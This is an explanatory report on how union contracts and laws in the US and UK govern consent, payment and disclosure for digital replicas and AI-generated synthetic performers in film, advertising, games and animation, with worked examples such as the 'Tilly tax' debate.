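# Consent, credit and disclosure for synthetic performers in creative work

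## What is a synthetic performer?

A synthetic performer is a software-generated figure or voice that passes for a human performer but is not recognisable as any particular real person. It differs from a digital replica, which is a software copy of a real, identifiable performer, used to create performances that the person never gave. Film studios, advertisers, game companies, audiobook publishers and record labels can now use either in work that once needed an actor, narrator or singer. Performers' unions, legislatures and online platforms have responded with rules about permission, payment and labelling. Many of the American rules are in contracts that SAG-AFTRA, the main US union of screen and voice performers, has negotiated with producers.

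### Copying a voice and inventing one

A voice clone is a digital replica of a voice alone, and it can speak any text a user types. To make one, a developer first trains a general speech model on recordings of many other speakers, so that it learns to turn text into plausible speech. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes models that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. A user can then clone a performer's voice from three seconds of audio.

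To copy a voice, a component called a speaker encoder reduces the sample to a list of numbers, the speaker embedding, which describes the character of the voice. In *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), a similar system, the list has the same length however long the recording is. The model uses the embedding and the new text to predict audio tokens, which are short coded units of sound, one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. A decoder then turns the tokens into a waveform. In one version of Qwen3-TTS, each step in the token sequence covers 80 milliseconds of speech and has sixteen codes, the first for what the voice pronounces and the other fifteen for how it sounds. A user who has a transcript of the sample can supply the recording and transcript instead of the embedding, which preserves more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

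The same family of models can also generate speech in a new voice from a typed description, such as "a hoarse, amused elderly woman", without a reference recording. No single speaker supplied that voice, though it could not exist without the speakers in the training data.

### Producing a person on screen

Most current video models work by removing noise. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from the software company Lightricks that generates picture and sound together. To train such a model, developers compress video clips into numerical form, add random noise, and adjust the network until it can remove the noise, guided by a written description. A user then supplies only the description. The model starts from pure noise and removes some at each step until a compressed clip remains, which decoders turn into frames and a soundtrack. In LTX-2, a network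 of 14 billion parameters handles the picture and one of 5 billion handles the sound, and the two constantly exchange information so that lips match speech.

A generative model prompted for a tired detective in her fifties will produce a character who fits that description. Many different faces would fit it, and running the prompt again from different random noise will produce another. Nothing in the procedure prevents a chance resemblance to a real person.

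To copy a particular person, the user adds a reference. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper from HeyGen, a company that sells talking avatars, describes a system that takes a video of the person, from a few seconds to several minutes long, and uses all of it while generating new footage. A short reference provides the face, and a longer one adds the person's talking rhythm, habitual expressions and gestures, so that the copy also moves like the person. A separate component clones the voice from as little as ten seconds of audio.

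The same tool can invent an actress from a sentence or copy a working actress from her photographs. Text-to-video models with sound ordinarily give the user no control over whose voice speaks. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports that one added layer and a fairly short round of further training let a model copy a voice from a brief recording. In a test with 30 speakers and 674 pairings of speaker and text, the modified model came closer to the reference voices than five dedicated cloning systems did, on three measures of speaker similarity. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) needs no modification. It accepts text alone, or text with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. A rule that classified performers by technology would not distinguish invented performers from copies, so the people who write the rules have mostly looked at the result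 and at what the user supplied.

### Where the line falls

The commercials contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with the advertising industry sets three conditions for a synthetic performer. It must give, and be intended to give, the clear impression of a human performer whom the producer knows or should know is not recognisable as any identifiable performer. It must not be voiced by a human, so a computer-generated face with an actor's voice does not qualify. It must also not be a digital replica, which the contract defines as a computer program that can independently generate new performances and that is made "in whole or in part" with a performer's voice, image or performance.

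The 2026 film and television contract, which members ratified with 91.4% in favour according to Screen Daily, defines the shorter term "Synthetic" similarly. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes it as an asset made with generative AI for a role in which the producer has hired no human. The asset must also pass for human, but it must not be recognisable or have a human voice. New York's advertising law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), likewise requires that the performer not be recognisable as an identifiable person.

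Recognisability matters so much because consent has to come from a particular person. An actor whom viewers can recognise in the output can refuse, set limits or ask for money. When viewers cannot recognise anyone, the producer needs no individual's permission, but performers as a group can still object that the figure has taken a job a human would have had. Payment follows the same division. An advertiser who uses a replica in place of a performer's own work pays that performer, while one who puts a synthetic performer in a commercial alongside a human actor pays a comparable sum into the health and pension plans that cover union members generally.

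There is an exception for what goes into the prompt. An advertiser who generates a face by typing a performer's name or uploading her photograph must get her consent and pay her at least a session fee, even if nobody would connect the face with her. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide to the 2023 film and television contract, gives the example of a character with performer A's eyes, B's nose and C's mouth. The producer would have to bargain with all three.

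Ordinary editing falls outside these rules. Film and television producers may reduce noise, correct pitch and timing, or touch up make-up and wardrobe without asking the performer again, and Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* reports a similar exemption for "processing practices" in games. In the commercials contract's examples, an advertiser may recolour a performer's shirt or add an echo to her voice, but needs her consent to change her hair colour or accent because those changes alter her physical traits.

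### The parties and what they can ask

The performer is the person whose voice or likeness the software copies, or whose work a synthetic performer replaces. The union bargains for performers as a group. The producer makes the film, advertisement, game or recording, and the model provider builds the system that generates the voice or image. The platform distributes the finished work.

A producer needs a performer's consent before using a replica. Credit is public acknowledgement of who performed, and the performer generally has to get it from the producer. Disclosure is for the audience, and whoever made the work usually has to provide it. In New York, the maker of an advertisement must disclose a synthetic performer if it actually knows that one appears. Newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that only carry the advertisement have no such duty. A platform may separately require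 the person who uploads a file to declare how they made it.

Union contracts bind only the producers that have signed them, so a union can influence a model provider that has not signed only indirectly. For example, advertisers need the union's consent to train generative AI on performances given under the commercials contract, or to authorise anyone else to do so. This limits the supply of training material but gives performers no claim under that contract against the model provider.

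Scale is the minimum pay that a union contract sets for a type of work, and performers can bargain for more. The session fee is the scale payment for making a commercial. In the rates that SAG-AFTRA (2026) published in April, it is $855.20 for a principal performer on camera and $643 for one who is only heard. Use fees are due when the commercial runs and can be much larger than the session fee. For example, a year on streaming platforms costs the advertiser $10,000 for each on-camera principal. The equivalent in film and television is residuals, which are further payments that principal performers receive each quarter as a film goes into distribution, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Low Budget*.

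Advertisers pay for replicas under the same system of session and use fees. For each new commercial in which a replica does work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the advertiser normally owes one and a half session fees ($1,282.80 for on-camera work at the April 2026 rate) plus use fees. It may count one session fee towards the use fees.

Where no contract applies, an American performer can turn to the right of publicity, which exists mostly under state law and lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. The law firm Manatt, in *New York Synthetic Performer Law*, names New York, California, Illinois and Tennessee among the states that have passed or widened such laws to address AI copies. The law firm Lowenstein notes that in New York the right can continue after the performer's death. Because the right protects a person's identity, it can help an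 actor who has been cloned but not one who lost a part to an invented face.

### Four cases

| Case | Is a real person recognisable? | Category | Who can consent? | Whom does a signatory pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned actor | Yes | Digital replica | The actor, or the estate after death | The actor |
| A voice licensed from a marketplace | Yes, even if few listeners know the name | Digital replica | The speaker, sometimes through the marketplace | The speaker, directly or through the marketplace |
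| An invented actress | No | Synthetic performer | No individual; the union bargains | Benefit plans in commercials; by negotiation in film and television |
| A voice blended from many speakers | No, if the blending works | Probably a synthetic performer, though the definitions differ | Probably no individual | Depends on the contract |

The cloned actor is the easiest case to classify. If a studio builds the copy in connection with the actor's job on a film, the copy is an employment-based digital replica. Under the 2026 contract, this is true even if the studio never scanned the actor and used only footage shot for the film. The studio owns the replica, but SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that the studio must go back to the actor for consent before using it in another project.

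With a marketplace voice, the speaker has usually recorded samples for a company that sells access to the clone. A producer who licenses the voice is using an independently created digital replica, one that did not come from employing the performer. Most listeners will never have heard of the speaker, but the tests depend on whether the person is identifiable, not on fame. The contracts differ on how much the speaker's deal with the marketplace settles. According to *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, a game producer needs no further consent if the performer authorised the supplier, and the parties can agree any price. An advertiser must still get the performer's consent to the particular use. The 2026 film and television contract requires at least an actor's minimum daily rate, plus residuals where a human in the part would have earned them.

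An invented actress, of whom Tilly Norwood is the best-known example, is not a real person, so she needs no protection or payment herself. Her makers may own the images and software, but they are not performers, and their permission does not resolve the complaint of the actors she competes with.

Blended voices are a harder case. The technique comes partly from research on disguising speakers to protect their privacy. *EASY* (2025) describes a method that averages the embeddings of randomly chosen speakers to create a "pseudo speaker" who matches no real person, then mixes the average with a randomly generated embedding. Several systems in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) use similar methods. Others replace the speaker's voice with the voice of one person chosen at random from a set of recordings. This hides the original speaker well enough, but the new voice is modelled on a real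 person, so a producer who bought it believing it was nobody's voice would be mistaken. Even a voice made by averaging could happen to sound like someone outside the pool of speakers.

If the blend resembles no one, it appears to escape the replica rules in games, where a replica must be "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. Davis+Gilbert point out, however, that the contract does not define the phrase. The commercials contract is less clear. Its definition of a replica has no recognisability test, and read literally, a program that blends forty performers' voices is made "in part" with each of them. On that reading, all forty would have to consent.

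The narrower reading is more likely to be right. The same contract has separate rules for training AI on performances and for putting a performer's recording into a prompt, and under the prompting rule, the result counts as a synthetic performer. If any use of a performer's voice were enough to make a replica, the prompting rule would apply to almost nothing.

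## What must a performer agree to before a replica is used?

Under SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract, a performer generally consents twice, first to the making of a digital replica and then to each use of it. The consent to use matters more in the long run because the studio usually owns the replica. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, which covers the 2023 contract, explains that an employer owns everything it creates from a performer's work on a film. Copyright law would let the employer reuse that material freely, but the union bargained for the consent clauses as exceptions, like the older ones that require a producer to ask and pay before reusing a clip.

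### The 2023 film and television terms

American film and television actors went on strike from July to November 2023, and AI was among the main issues. Some members on the picket lines wanted an outright ban. SAG-AFTRA sought limits instead, partly because American labour law requires employers to bargain only over wages, hours and working conditions, and AI raises issues both within and outside those subjects. The union also worried that a ban would have unintended consequences, since it has no control over companies that do not bargain with it.

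The contract that ended the strike requires a studio to notify a principal performer and get her consent at least 48 hours before scanning her, or when it hires her if the scan is less than 48 hours away. Previously, a crew could send an actor on set to the scanner without warning.

A performer's consent must be "clear and conspicuous". SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, gives the usual legal meaning as wording that a person can reasonably understand and that draws attention to what she is agreeing to. The consent can be in a separate rider or in a passage of the main contract set in capitals, bold or larger type. Either way, the performer must sign or initial it separately, so a bold paragraph above a single signature at the end of the contract is not enough.

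The studio must also give a reasonably specific description of how it intends to use the replica. It cannot get permission once for a whole television series, but it may ask about several episodes or films together if it identifies each one and describes the use in each. It must ask again if its plans change. A description such as "the replica will complete the character's fall from the roof in episode 4" would probably be enough, while "any use in the series" would not.

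How much detail "reasonably specific" requires is debatable. A commentator in Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* thought the terms would stop studios from stockpiling replicas for later films, but singled out this phrase from a summary that the article found vague in many places. SAG-AFTRA told members it was confident that an arbitrator would read the phrase as requiring a specific description, because courts have interpreted "reasonably" in similar settings before. It also asked members to contact the union if a description seemed inadequate, which helps most if they do it before signing.

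Some uses needed no consent under the 2023 terms. A studio could use a replica to alter a performance if the result did not depart from the work as "scripted, performed and/or recorded". It could also use one to dub the performance into another language, an exception the union accepted because its contracts already permitted dubbing. For an independently created replica, a producer could skip consent where the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech would protect the use, as in satire, docudrama and biographical films.

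Background actors, the extras in crowd scenes, have similar consent rights and further protection. A studio may not use their replicas to avoid hiring the number of extras the contract requires. It also may not scan an extra for a day and then use the replica for the rest of a week when it would otherwise have employed that person.

When a performer has died, the producer must ask the performer's authorised representative, usually the estate, for consent. If the producer cannot find a representative, it may ask the union, SAG-AFTRA, which has promised to check first that the producer has tried every reasonable way to find one. SAG-AFTRA advises representatives to enter their details in a state registry where one exists, as in California. It also planned a system for members to leave instructions about how the union should answer such requests. According to the union, this clause protects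 dead performers better than most state law, because even states with a right of publicity after death offer limited protection against use in creative works such as films.

Some performers had signed older contracts that allowed a studio to use their "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA considers such clauses void, arguing that employers must bargain with the union about replicas, but it acknowledged in the FAQs that no arbitrator had ruled on the question. Either way, the 2023 terms cover any later use of those scans.

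### What changed in 2026

Members ratified the current contract on 4 June 2026, though only about 19% of those eligible voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). It runs until 30 June 2030. Film and television contracts usually last three years, but the studios proposed a fourth for stability. *Summer 2026* (2026), an issue of SAG-AFTRA's magazine, reports that the union agreed only after the employers made the extra year worthwhile. One drawback is that the AI terms will probably stay the same for four years, however much the software improves.

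Several of the changes close gaps in the 2023 wording. One classifies a replica built only from a film's own footage as employment-based. SAG-AFTRA had described employment-based replicas as made with the performer's participation, for example in a scan, so a studio might have argued that a replica made without a scan was independently created. The exceptions for satire and docudrama would then have applied, and the contract would have set no minimum payment.

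A second gap concerned the word "scripted". Suppose an actress films a scene in March in which her character denies a theft, and in May the writers change the denial to a confession. A studio could have used her replica to change the line without asking her, by arguing that the altered scene followed the script. The Association of Talent Agents explains that "scripted" now refers only to a script the studio gave the performer by the last day she performed the scene. The May rewrite would therefore require her consent.

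The contract also reverses the rule on dubbing. Studios will need consent to dub a performance with a replica in productions that begin principal photography, the main period of filming, on or after 1 July 2027. A studio that begins filming in June 2027 can still dub the production without consent, even if it does the dubbing in 2028.

SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that the 2023 terms let a studio keep using a replica during a strike, within the limits of any consent the performer had already given. Now a studio may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes this as a ban on replacing performers with their replicas during a strike. Because the rule depends on whether a use requires consent, not on whether the performer has given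 it, consent signed before a strike should no longer allow the studio to use the replica during it.

The 2023 contract had no terms on storing replicas, and the union relied on state laws about personal data. Under the 2026 contract, a studio must restrict access to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access, use or copying. The studio may not use a performer's fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except in security devices such as a fingerprint lock on a set door.

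A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for the performer's contractual protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer promises in writing to honour those protections and accept arbitration of disputes. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot unreasonably refuse. SAG-AFTRA already held in 2023 that a buyer would need the performer's consent for any new use, but it warned that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. The new clause lets performers pursue the seller if the buyer ignores its obligations, although a bankrupt seller may have little money to recover.

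A studio must have an "articulable business reason" when it asks a performer to be scanned for an employment-based replica, but it does not have to volunteer the reason when it hires them. It may not use a minor's replica to show the minor nude or in simulated sexual activity, no matter who consents.

### An example: from one film to its sequel

Suppose a studio filming a thriller in late 2026 wants to scan an actress because the script includes a fall too dangerous for her to perform. The fall is the studio's business reason for the scan. If the scan is at ten o'clock on a Thursday, the studio must notify her and get her consent by ten o'clock that Tuesday. She signs one consent for the scan and another for the described use of her replica in the fall.

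While editing the thriller, the studio can use the replica to adjust her performance without asking her, provided the changes stay within the scene as she performed it or the script she had at the time. If the editors want the replica to deliver a new speech, the studio has to ask her.

Two years later the studio wants to use the replica in a sequel. It owns the data, but it needs her permission, and in most cases it must pay her again. Her 2026 consent covers the sequel only if the studio named that film at the time and described what the replica would do in it. A studio that planned the two films together might have done so. If nobody had written the sequel yet, the studio could hardly have described a scene in it, so it must now describe the new use and ask for her consent.

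If she refuses, the studio can recast the part or write the character out. It cannot build a second replica from footage of the first film, because the no-scan clause covers that copy too. It also cannot generate a supposedly new performer who looks like her, because a figure that viewers can recognise as her is a replica.

If she instead agrees, but the union goes on strike before the studio has used the replica, the studio must wait. If she has died, the request goes to her estate. If the studio has sold the replica, the buyer needs the same permission. The studio also needs her consent to dub the sequel into Spanish in her cloned voice, because filming began after July 2027.

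### Games and commercials

The games contract is stricter about sequels than the film contract. For most uses, a games company cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires the performer and must negotiate for it later, according to Technology Law. A film studio with a finished script for the second film may ask for consent to both films on the first day.

This contract followed an 11-month strike in 2024 and 2025. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called the strike "grueling and excruciating" in Value the Markets' *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly year-long strike*. A spokesperson for the producers called the contract's AI protections "industry-leading". Members ratified the contract in July 2025, and it runs through October 2028.

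The performer consents in a separate document or a rider that she specifically signs. The description of the replica's use must disclose whether that includes "real-time generation", in which a character produces new lines during play, as a chatbot does. It must also disclose whether the replica will deliver sensitive material such as profanity or racial slurs. These disclosures matter because, with real-time generation, the lines do not exist when she signs, so she can agree only to the character and the kind of material.

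Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performer's pay. Pay for a vocal replica depends on the number of lines generated, so the calculation should also give her some idea of how much the company used her voice. Because the report comes after release, it can help her prove a breach or claim unpaid money, but it can't prevent the use.

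Advertisers have more freedom to obtain consent early. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025) summarises the terms from the advertisers' side, for which Marcus was chief negotiator. The producer gives 48 hours' notice, or less for late hires, before the performer works on the replica or before it is created or used. The performer signs either a standard rider to her employment contract or a separate document.

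She may also agree at that point to performances in commercials nobody has hired her for yet. The description must cover those performances, and the new commercials must be for the same advertiser and product line. Production must begin within the first commercial's maximum period of use. That period is now 24 months and starts ten business days after on-camera filming begins.

For example, an actor who makes a toothpaste advertisement could agree that day to let his replica appear in the same company's next two toothpaste advertisements. A shampoo advertisement would probably need new consent. The contract's rules about changing the beginning or end of a commercial put toothpaste and shampoo in different product classes, and "product line" is probably divided in a similar way.

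These terms suit advertisers, who often make many versions of a campaign in quick succession. But under them the performer must also decide about later work when she knows least about it and has most reason to please the employer. The limits on product and time reduce the risk to her but do not remove it.

Another exception lets advertisers continue to alter or replicate performers with older digital technologies, even ones with AI components, if they do so in line with past practice. An advertiser could try to stretch this exception, since "past practice" has no precise boundary, but the SAG-AFTRA contract forbids using computer-generated images or voices, which it calls "digital doubles", to evade its terms.

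### Animation and the United Kingdom

In animation the voice is usually the actor's whole performance, so a voice clone could replace all of it. In October 2026 SAG-AFTRA members ratified new four-year contracts for television and basic cable animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) lists expanded AI protections among the gains in the television deal.

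British performers depend even more on their contracts because UK law gives people no general right to control the use of their image. Equity, the performers' union, negotiates film and television terms with Pact, the trade body for most UK production companies, and the two had last agreed terms in 2021. C21Media's *Equity gives update on AI dispute with Pact* reports that they modelled their AI framework on the 2023 American deal.

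From 16 to 30 November 2026, Equity balloted almost 8,000 members on an offer and recommended that they accept it (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). If they accepted, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of the AI clauses, which is more detailed than Equity's public summary. A producer would need the performer's permission for each project in which it used her replica, would have to pay her, and could allow access only to people with a legitimate business need. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) adds that contracts would make clear that permission covers a specific project and is not "blanket consent".

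The offer would also bar producers from using replicas during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use". The summary of the American contract uses the same words. Producers of the British sequel would therefore face much the same rules as producers of the American one. They would have to make a new request for the new film and could not use the replica during a strike.

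Equity has a separate agreement for programmes that the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C commissions. Members approved it in 2026, and it requires informed consent before a producer digitally recreates a performance or reuses one.

### Training AI on performances

Performers who want a say over whether a company uses their performance to train a general AI model need a contract term separate from their consent to a replica. The replica clauses would not cover the invented voices and faces that such a model produces, and most of the contracts give performers little say over training.

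In 2023 SAG-AFTRA did not win a ban on AI training or a requirement that performers consent to it. The union told members that the law was unsettled, with court cases and a Copyright Office study under way, and that no other Hollywood union had won a requirement of express consent either. The Writers Guild had reserved the right to argue that its contract or other law prohibits training on its members' work. SAG-AFTRA said it had kept the same right, although its contract did not mention it.

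The 2026 film and television contract adds a requirement that a studio notify the union in writing when it licenses performances to an unaffiliated company, for payment, to train a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public. If the union asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, including any payment to performers.

Under the clause, a studio would have to notify the union if it licensed its films to an outside company for a public video generator. The clause would not apply if the studio trained its own model or supplied a sister company, or if the outside company paid nothing or built a system only for internal use. Even when the clause does apply, the union can ask for money but cannot block the licence, and the actors in the films have no individual say. The main benefit may be that the union would learn which studios are selling performances and on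 what terms.

The commercials contract goes much further by requiring union consent for training. Because the union decides, not the individual performer, an advertiser cannot make permission to train a condition of hiring her. Technology Law's account of the full games contract describes terms on consent, payment and reporting but none on training.

Training was also the main obstacle in the UK. In Televisual's *Equity to ballot members on AI protections*, a Pact spokesperson distinguished "outputs", such as replicas and digital de-aging, from "inputs", the data used to build AI systems, and said the two sides had already agreed on consent and payment for outputs. But Equity also argued, according to Screen Daily's *Equity AI ballot*, that no producer, content owner or third party should train AI on performers' data without the performers' informed consent.

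The November 2026 offer contains no explicit protection of that kind, as Equity told its members. Its general secretary, Paul W. Fleming, still called the package "the best AI provisions in the business". That claim is hard to support on training, because the American commercials contract gives the union there a veto.

### Can a performer who needs the job refuse?

The consent clauses rely on performers being able to say no, but an actor with rent to pay and no other offers may feel that he cannot, and the producer can hire someone else if he refuses to be scanned. When members asked SAG-AFTRA whether a producer could refuse to hire them for declining a scan, the union replied that "the short answer is yes". It added that producers have always been free to reject people for any lawful reason, and that some already made scanning a condition of employment, though less openly.

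For the scan itself, the 2023 terms mostly give performers advance notice. They know before accepting a job that it includes a scan, and they can ask their agent or the union about it. An actor hired the day before filming has less time to do this, because the studio may ask for consent when it hires him.

The "articulable business reason" rule should discourage studios from routinely scanning everyone, but only modestly. The studio only has to be able to state a reason, and a performer who does not know the reason will find it hard to challenge. The Association of Talent Agents describes the rule as applying to requests for a scan, so a studio that builds a replica from ordinary footage may not need such a reason.

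The contracts offer more protection against later uses. An actor who agrees to a scan because he needs the work has not agreed to its use in a sequel. If the studio later asks for that use, he can refuse without losing the first job, and if audiences know him in the part, the studio may find it expensive to replace him. The games contract protects this second decision best because it generally prevents the employer from asking for consent too early. Under the film contract, a studio may make consent to several films part of the original offer if it can describe them in enough detail, and an advertiser can do much the same within one product line.

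An actor with a small part has much less bargaining power, even at the second request. The studio can cheaply recast a shopkeeper with two lines, so the actor who played him may accept whatever terms it offers. Rules that apply regardless of what a performer signs protect him better. He cannot sign away the minimum pay, and a studio cannot use his replica during a strike even if he needs the money. The rules on the number of extras and on sexual depictions of minors work the same way.

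Performers can also refuse together. In December 2025 Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set in order to secure AI protections. Turnout was 75.1%, and 99.6% of those who voted said they would. If nearly everyone refuses, a producer cannot easily hire another actor instead. But the ballot was only indicative, and members would have needed a statutory ballot before they could legally take industrial action. Eleven months later the union recommended an offer without the explicit training protection it had sought. Pact had said before the result that consent for replicas was no longer in dispute, so it is unclear how much performers gained from the vote.

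A performer not covered by these agreements has only the contract he can negotiate for himself and whatever protection the law provides. California, for example, makes some vague replica clauses unenforceable when neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer.

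## When may a producer use a synthetic performer, and at what price?

Studios that have signed SAG-AFTRA's 2026 film and television contract may use a synthetic performer in a human role only if it adds something significant that neither an actor nor a digital replica could. They must bargain with the union before using any synthetic performer, and the contract sets no price. Advertisers, however, pay a set amount into the union's benefit plans for each synthetic performer in a commercial that also has a human actor on camera.

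### Tilly Norwood and the "Tilly tax"

Eline van der Velden and her company, Particle6, created the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood in 2025. That September, SAG-AFTRA condemned the character in a statement, which Pixelated Geek's *SAG-AFTRA releases statement on Synthetic Performer* (2025) reproduces. The union said the character had no life experience or emotion to draw on and created "the problem of using stolen performances to put actors out of work". It also warned that producers who had signed its contracts generally had to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer.

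Particle6's website *Tilly Norwood*, written in the character's voice, describes her as "an awareness project" and asks for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. In July 2026 her creator, van der Velden, argued in CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* that the character creates work for Hollywood's creative workers and does not take work from actors. The same month, CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* reported on her first leading role. The film may well employ writers, animators and editors, but an actress would ordinarily have played the lead.

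During its 2026 negotiations with the studios, SAG-AFTRA proposed a "Tilly tax", named after the character Tilly Norwood. The fee would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real actor (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*). Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the union had to "make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, a producer would have paid into a compensation fund whatever a union member would have earned in the role. Advertisers had already agreed to something similar in April 2025, five months before the union's statement about Tilly Norwood.

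The studios bargain through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Two studio sources told TheWrap that the alliance would not consider the tax because studios had not yet used synthetic performers and the question was hypothetical. Studios have long resisted contract terms for technology that has no established pattern of use, which contributed to the deadlock over AI in 2023.

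The advertisers' agreement shows that a fixed payment is possible without precedent, although film is a harder case. Commercials have standard rates for sessions and use, while a leading film actor negotiates a fee, and nobody can say what an invented star would have earned. The tax also had drawbacks for actors, because a studio that paid it could have used as many synthetic performers as it liked, and the money would have gone to a fund instead of the actor who lost the part.

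### The test in the 2026 film contract

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), a bulletin for members, says the 2023 contract required a studio that wanted to use a synthetic performer to notify the union and bargain. The 2026 contract keeps that duty and adds several commitments, which the Association of Talent Agents summarises. The studios accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or series. A replica can count as human performance here, so the studio also has to show that the synthetic performer adds significant value compared with a replica.

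Notice and bargaining follow a strict schedule, and Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that he expects the process, including any arbitration, to take about a month. A studio would have to allow for that month when it books soundstages, locations and crew.

If a studio breaks any of these commitments, the union can take it to arbitration and seek damages "not necessarily limited" to what a human would have earned in the role. Suppose a human would have earned $50,000 and the union wins half of such cases. If damages were capped at the actor's pay, a studio that broke a commitment would lose at most $25,000 on average, half the cost of hiring the actor. For the average loss to equal that cost, damages would have to average $100,000 in the cases the union wins, which an arbitrator can now award but does not have to.

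A studio that says it does "not intend" to do something promises less than one that says it will not. The union's right to arbitrate suggests that both sides meant the statement to be binding, but a studio could still argue that its intentions had changed.

"Significant additional value" is even vaguer, and insiders told TheWrap that the two sides had not agreed on a definition. The value must be "to the motion picture", which suggests that saving the studio money does not qualify. But a studio could argue that it spent the savings on making the film better. The commercials contract explicitly prohibits advertisers from using synthetic performers "primarily or materially for reasons of economy".

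### Two examples

Suppose a script calls for a stranger to fall from a burning crane, and the studio wants to generate the stranger because no stunt performer could do the fall safely. The synthetic clearly adds value over a human on set, since the film could not otherwise have the shot. Crabtree-Ireland says danger is one of the reasons producers usually give for wanting a synthetic.

A replica of a stunt performer could fall from the crane just as safely. Crabtree-Ireland thinks replicas and synthetics can do nearly the same things, and says the union would press the studio to explain why it could not use a replica. On that view, the stunt fails the test. The studio might have a better case if it had looked for a performer willing to be replicated and found nobody. If it had already cast an actor as the stranger, the test would not apply, because a performer counts as synthetic only if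 the producer has hired no human for the role.

For the second example, suppose a courtroom drama needs 80 spectators in the public gallery, and the studio wants to generate them to save a day's wages. This should be an easy case for the union, because real people can easily sit in a gallery and generated spectators would look no better and add nothing to the film. The studio could not switch to replicas either, because the contract forbids using them to avoid hiring the required number of extras.

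A stadium crowd of 60,000 is a harder case. No production would hire that many people, so most of the figures would not be taking roles "that would otherwise be performed by a human". The definition also requires a clear impression of a human performer, which a distant figure a few pixels high may not give. The studio would have a strong argument that the upper tiers aren't covered, but a weak one for the front rows, where it would normally have seated extras.

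Using a synthetic performer is probably most likely to pass when the character is synthetic within the story, a case Crabtree-Ireland himself mentioned. A film about an AI-generated pop star might gain something from showing a generated figure. The union could still argue that an actress, or her replica, would play the part better.

### How much will the test restrain studios?

Union leaders expect these provisions to keep the use of AI actors to a minimum, according to Dalton. Crabtree-Ireland's argument relies partly on the vagueness that critics complain about. He told TheWrap that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". A studio takes a risk whenever it uses a synthetic performer, because it can't know in advance what an arbitrator will accept.

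That is plausible for a studio deciding on one minor role, where a month's delay and possible arbitration could easily cost more than hiring an actor. It is less convincing for a studio planning a series around a synthetic lead. Such a studio could afford the lawyers and could wait, and a single favourable ruling would remove much of the uncertainty for everyone else.

The arrangement gives studios flexibility. They avoided a fixed charge on something they had barely tried, and they can argue each case on its facts. A studio could count an unusual visual style, or a scene on an otherwise impossible scale, as "significant additional value". Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, thinks the arrangement will let the two sides discuss real projects as the technology develops and, if necessary, make the rules more concrete in the next contract, which may not come until 2030.

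World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026), an openly partisan attack on the actors' and writers' contracts as a whole, calls them a "coordinated betrayal" by union officials. A more limited criticism is that the union gave up a payment it could have calculated in exchange for a standard that nobody has tested. No dispute over the standard appears to have become public between July and early December 2026. The standard may be deterring studios, or they may have had no plans to use synthetics, as they said during the negotiations. The parties could also have settled a dispute privately.

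The test binds only signatories, so a company that has never signed a SAG-AFTRA contract can cast an invented actor without notifying anyone. Such a company would find it harder to use a copy of a union actor, because the union forbids members to consent to replica performances in film, television or commercials made outside its contracts. The film contract, by contrast, gives its signatories more reason to use the copy.

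Netflix has had its own agreement with the union since 2019. Netflix and the union reached a tentative deal on a new one on 17 November 2026 (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*). A dispute over a synthetic performer in a production under Netflix's agreement would depend on its terms, which may differ from those of the AMPTP agreement.

### What replicas cost in film, television and games

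The film test compares synthetics with replicas, so a studio that fails it may turn to a replica, which has a minimum price. When a studio uses an employment-based replica in the film it was made for, the performer's pay depends on production days, the days the same work would have taken in person. If an actor works two days at a daily rate and his replica does work that would have taken him a third day, the studio owes him three days' pay.

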